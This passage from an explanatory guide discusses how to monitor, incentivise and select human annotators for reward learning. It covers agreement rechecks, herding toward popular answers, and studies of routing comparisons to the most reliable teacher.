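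**Rechecks.** Annotators get tired, lose interest or start pasting the questions into a chatbot, so a good score in March is weaker evidence of good work in September. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes one way to monitor this. The project generally gave 5 per cent of its tasks to ten labellers each, and occasionally checked how well their rankings agreed. Although only 5 per cent of tasks are shared, they take up about a third of all judgments, but each person builds up 100 shared items after about 290 tasks. The company could use these items to rerun the ranking, and give an expert the cases on which a previously good annotator has begun to disagree with everyone else.

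This procedure needs much less expert time at the start than the InstructGPT screening, because nobody has to answer all the screening questions in advance, but it relies more heavily on assumptions about how applicants make mistakes. A company that already employs several toxicologists would do better to write an answer key and use the ranking only to find faulty questions and suspicious groups.

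### When people know how they are scored

Applicants who know that the company scores them by agreement have a reason to give the answer they expect others to give. Liu, Cai and colleagues studied a different problem, how payment affects effort, so this claim rests on reasoning rather than on an experiment.

Suppose a specialist knows the answers to all sixty questions. On fifty of them, 80 per cent of the other applicants also choose the correct option. The other ten involve a common misconception that she has seen often enough to recognise. On these, 70 per cent of the other applicants choose the same wrong option and 30 per cent choose the right one.

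| Specialist's strategy | Average agreement with others | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct answer every time | 72% | 100% |
| Gives the popular answer every time | 78% | 83% |

She gains 6 points of agreement by giving ten answers she knows are wrong. The company needs her most on those ten questions, because the crowd can answer the others without her.

If many applicants did this, their agreement would rise and the data would look better. The leading eigenvalue would be larger, and the fitted model's reported errors would be smaller. A company could not tell from the response matrix alone that this had happened.

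Scoring against an employer's opinions creates a similar incentive. A candidate for the InstructGPT work could have done well by guessing what the researchers would prefer, without sharing their judgment. The summarisation project's regular feedback to labellers may have taught them to judge summaries better or just to predict what the researchers would say, and an agreement rate doesn't show which.

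A company can reduce the incentive by rewarding correct answers even when they are unpopular. It could tell applicants, truthfully, that some questions have known answers and that these count most. It could also invite them to mark answers where they expect to be in the minority and explain why. An expert would read only these explanations, and good ones would earn extra credit. Annotators already doing the work could receive a bonus for each disagreement that an expert upholds. This might encourage some people to disagree for the sake of it, so disagreements that the expert rejects should carry a penalty.

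The wording of the test instructions also matters. Asking people to "choose the answer most experts would give" encourages them to predict other people's answers. The company can avoid this by asking them to "choose the answer you would act on if this were your patient."

### Choosing whom to ask, query by query

A qualification round passes or fails each person once, and projects then usually treat everyone who passed alike, whatever the topic. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, study how to learn from teachers whose reliability depends on the question. They use the standard model with a reliability parameter β, but let β vary with the pair being compared, so that each teacher's β is high in a particular area.

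They trained simulated robots on comparisons from four simulated teachers with different specialities. One version picked a teacher at random for each query, and the other picked the teacher with the highest β for that query. The table gives the average final reward over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Task | Random teacher | Most expert teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 396 ± 338 | 756 ± 334 |
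| Walking | 259 ± 186 | 890 ± 95 |

The gain in walking is clear, but results on the pole task varied so much that five runs leave some doubt. Some pairs fell outside every teacher's speciality, for example because they compared two very different movements. The averages rose slightly further, to 794 and 939, when the system favoured pairs that showed similar movements and on which its reward models disagreed.

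The system knew every teacher's β for every query, which no real project does. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge this and call estimating expertise a challenge for future work. The results therefore show how much a project could gain from sending questions to the right people, but they don't show how to identify those people. The toxicology company could approximate this knowledge by ranking applicants separately on plant poisons, pesticides and drugs, but with twenty questions on each topic, those rankings would contain many errors.

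Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, also consider when it is worth asking anyone at all. Their example is a system that recommends conferences to a doctoral student. The conferences offer different mixes of three types of paper, and the system doesn't know how relevant each type is to the student. Each day it can either recommend a conference, which earns a relevance score that it never sees, or skip that day's recommendation and ask one of three professors which of two types is more relevant.

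Their method, active teacher selection, repeats four steps:

1. Keep a probability for each possible combination of relevance scores and conference contents.
2. For each available action, including asking each professor, simulate many ways in which the future might go.
3. Take the action with the highest expected total relevance, counting later days somewhat less.
4. Update the probabilities with the paper type or the professor's answer that results.

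The system therefore asks only when the answer might change what it recommends. The best professor to ask is sometimes a less reliable one. An almost perfect professor prefers the more relevant type nearly every time, whether it leads by 1 point or by 3. A professor with β = 0.5 prefers it 62 per cent of the time when it leads by 1 and 82 per cent when it leads by 3, so the system can estimate the size of the lead from how often she makes mistakes, though this takes many questions.

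Freedman and colleagues tested the method on twenty simulated versions of the problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. They compared it with fixed schedules, which are closer to how most feedback projects work. These gathered information for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning. Active selection earned the most relevance and learned the scores most accurately. A version that could choose when to ask, but not whom, did much worse and usually failed to identify the best conference.

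The comparison with the fixed schedules may overstate the method's advantage, because the schedules had to consult the middle professor, whose β was 0.01. Even if one type of paper led another by 8 points, this professor would prefer it only 52 per cent of the time. A schedule that used the best professor would have been a fairer comparison. The other comparison doesn't have this problem, so it is stronger evidence that it helps to know who is reliable.

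The method needs a β for each teacher. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it by having all the teachers compare the same pair repeatedly. If a teacher picks the better item with probability P, and the items differ in reward by d, then

ln(P/(1 - P)) = βd

A teacher who is right 90 per cent of the time has log-odds of 2.20, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time has log-odds of 0.41. Both judge the same pair, so the difference d cancels and the first teacher is 5.4 times as reliable. In simulations with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to tell a guesser from an expert, but not to rank twenty qualified toxicologists. Real people would also remember their earlier answer to the same pair, so a company would have to use many different pairs and estimate the rewards and reliabilities together.

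Active teacher selection isn't ready for training language models, because it keeps a table of possible scores for a handful of items, whereas a reward model has to score any text. Freedman and colleagues think approximate methods could extend it, and that simpler rules based on the same trade-off could be useful at any scale. The toxicology company could start with such a rule by sending each comparison to two cheaper annotators who passed the qualification round, and paying a senior toxicologist to decide only when they disagree. She wouldn't see the comparisons on which both make the same mistake, so the company should also send her a random sample of the comparisons they agree on.

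The method also assumes that all teachers want the same thing and differ only in how reliably they report it. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, in which case the system would ask some groups too rarely. They suggest auditing the estimates for such bias and limiting how unevenly the system distributes questions.
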